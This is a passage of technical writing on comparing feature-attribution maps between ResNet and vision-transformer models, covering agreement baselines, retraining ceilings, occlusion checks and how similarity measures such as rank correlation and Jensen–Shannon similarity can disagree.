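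A common grid also removes differences in texture. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* applied one gradient method to two ResNets and a ViT-B/16 with the same training, and only the transformer's maps had visible blocks the size of its patches.

All four maps should explain the same class, even if one network predicts a different one, and they should all use logits or all use probabilities. One can start with the ResNet's last feature maps and the tokens entering the transformer's last attention layer, then repeat the comparison at other relative depths where both tools work.

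A raw agreement score needs a floor and a ceiling for comparison. The floor, as in the randomisation tests, is the average agreement between maps of unrelated photographs, such as the ResNet's map of a dog and the transformer's map of a teapot. The ceiling comes from training each network twice and comparing the two runs' maps, made with the same tool. Re Depaolini and Hasson estimate the highest correlation to expect between two noisy sets of scores as the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For these maps, that gives a ceiling of 0.6 if the ResNet's two runs correlate at 0.9 and the transformer's at 0.4.

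Suppose the ResNet and transformer maps then have a correlation of 0.45. If the floor is 0.30, this correlation is halfway from the floor to the ceiling (0.15/0.30 = 0.5). If the floor is 0.05, it is 73% of the way.

The two runs should differ in all their weights. Re Depaolini and Hasson retrained only the last layers, so their correlations of up to 0.99 are probably too high to use as ceilings. Even with this limited retraining, the top 5% of pixels in two versions of DenseNet161 had an average overlap of only 0.41, although the two versions' predictions correlated at 0.90. An overlap of 0.4 between two different networks could therefore be as high as one can expect.

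One can also compare the networks without either tool by covering the same squares of the photograph for each network and correlating their drops in the "dog" logit. If the drops match but the maps don't, the conflict probably comes from the tools. As with other removal tests, it is best to try several kinds of cover.

Whether two maps appear to agree can depend on the measure used. In Stefani and colleagues' X-ray experiment, the maps of a third kind of network, Vision Mamba, had a Jensen–Shannon similarity of 0.82 with the radiologist's gaze but a linear correlation of −0.01. Jensen–Shannon similarity treats each map as a distribution that sums to one, and it equals 1 for identical maps. Stefani and colleagues infer that the maps covered the right region but weighted its parts incorrectly. However, two maps spread thinly over almost the whole X-ray could also produce these scores without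 identifying any region. A baseline score computed from unrelated X-rays would help to distinguish these cases.

Two maps of four cells, (0.9, 0.4, 0.1, 0.0) and (0.7, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1), show how much the measures can differ. The last column gives the average score over all possible shuffles of one map's cells. The Jensen–Shannon similarity is computed after setting the lowest value of each map to zero, as Stefani and colleagues do.

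| Measure | Score | Average after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon similarity | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Share of pairs in the same order | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Rank correlation | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Linear correlation | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Share of the top two cells in common | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Overlap of the top two cells | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The maps agree well by rank correlation, but their top two cells overlap slightly less than those of shuffled maps do on average, with one cell shared out of the three that appear in either pair. The results differ because the maps have the same highest and lowest cells but rank the middle two in opposite order, and the cut-off for the top region falls between those two.

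Researchers should therefore choose the measure before they see the maps. They can use rank correlation to compare the whole layout, including the background, or the overlap of top regions to check whether both maps highlight the same part of the dog. Overlap is closer to what practitioners look at, since 21 of the 25 people Krishna and colleagues interviewed called the top features the most critical information in an explanation.
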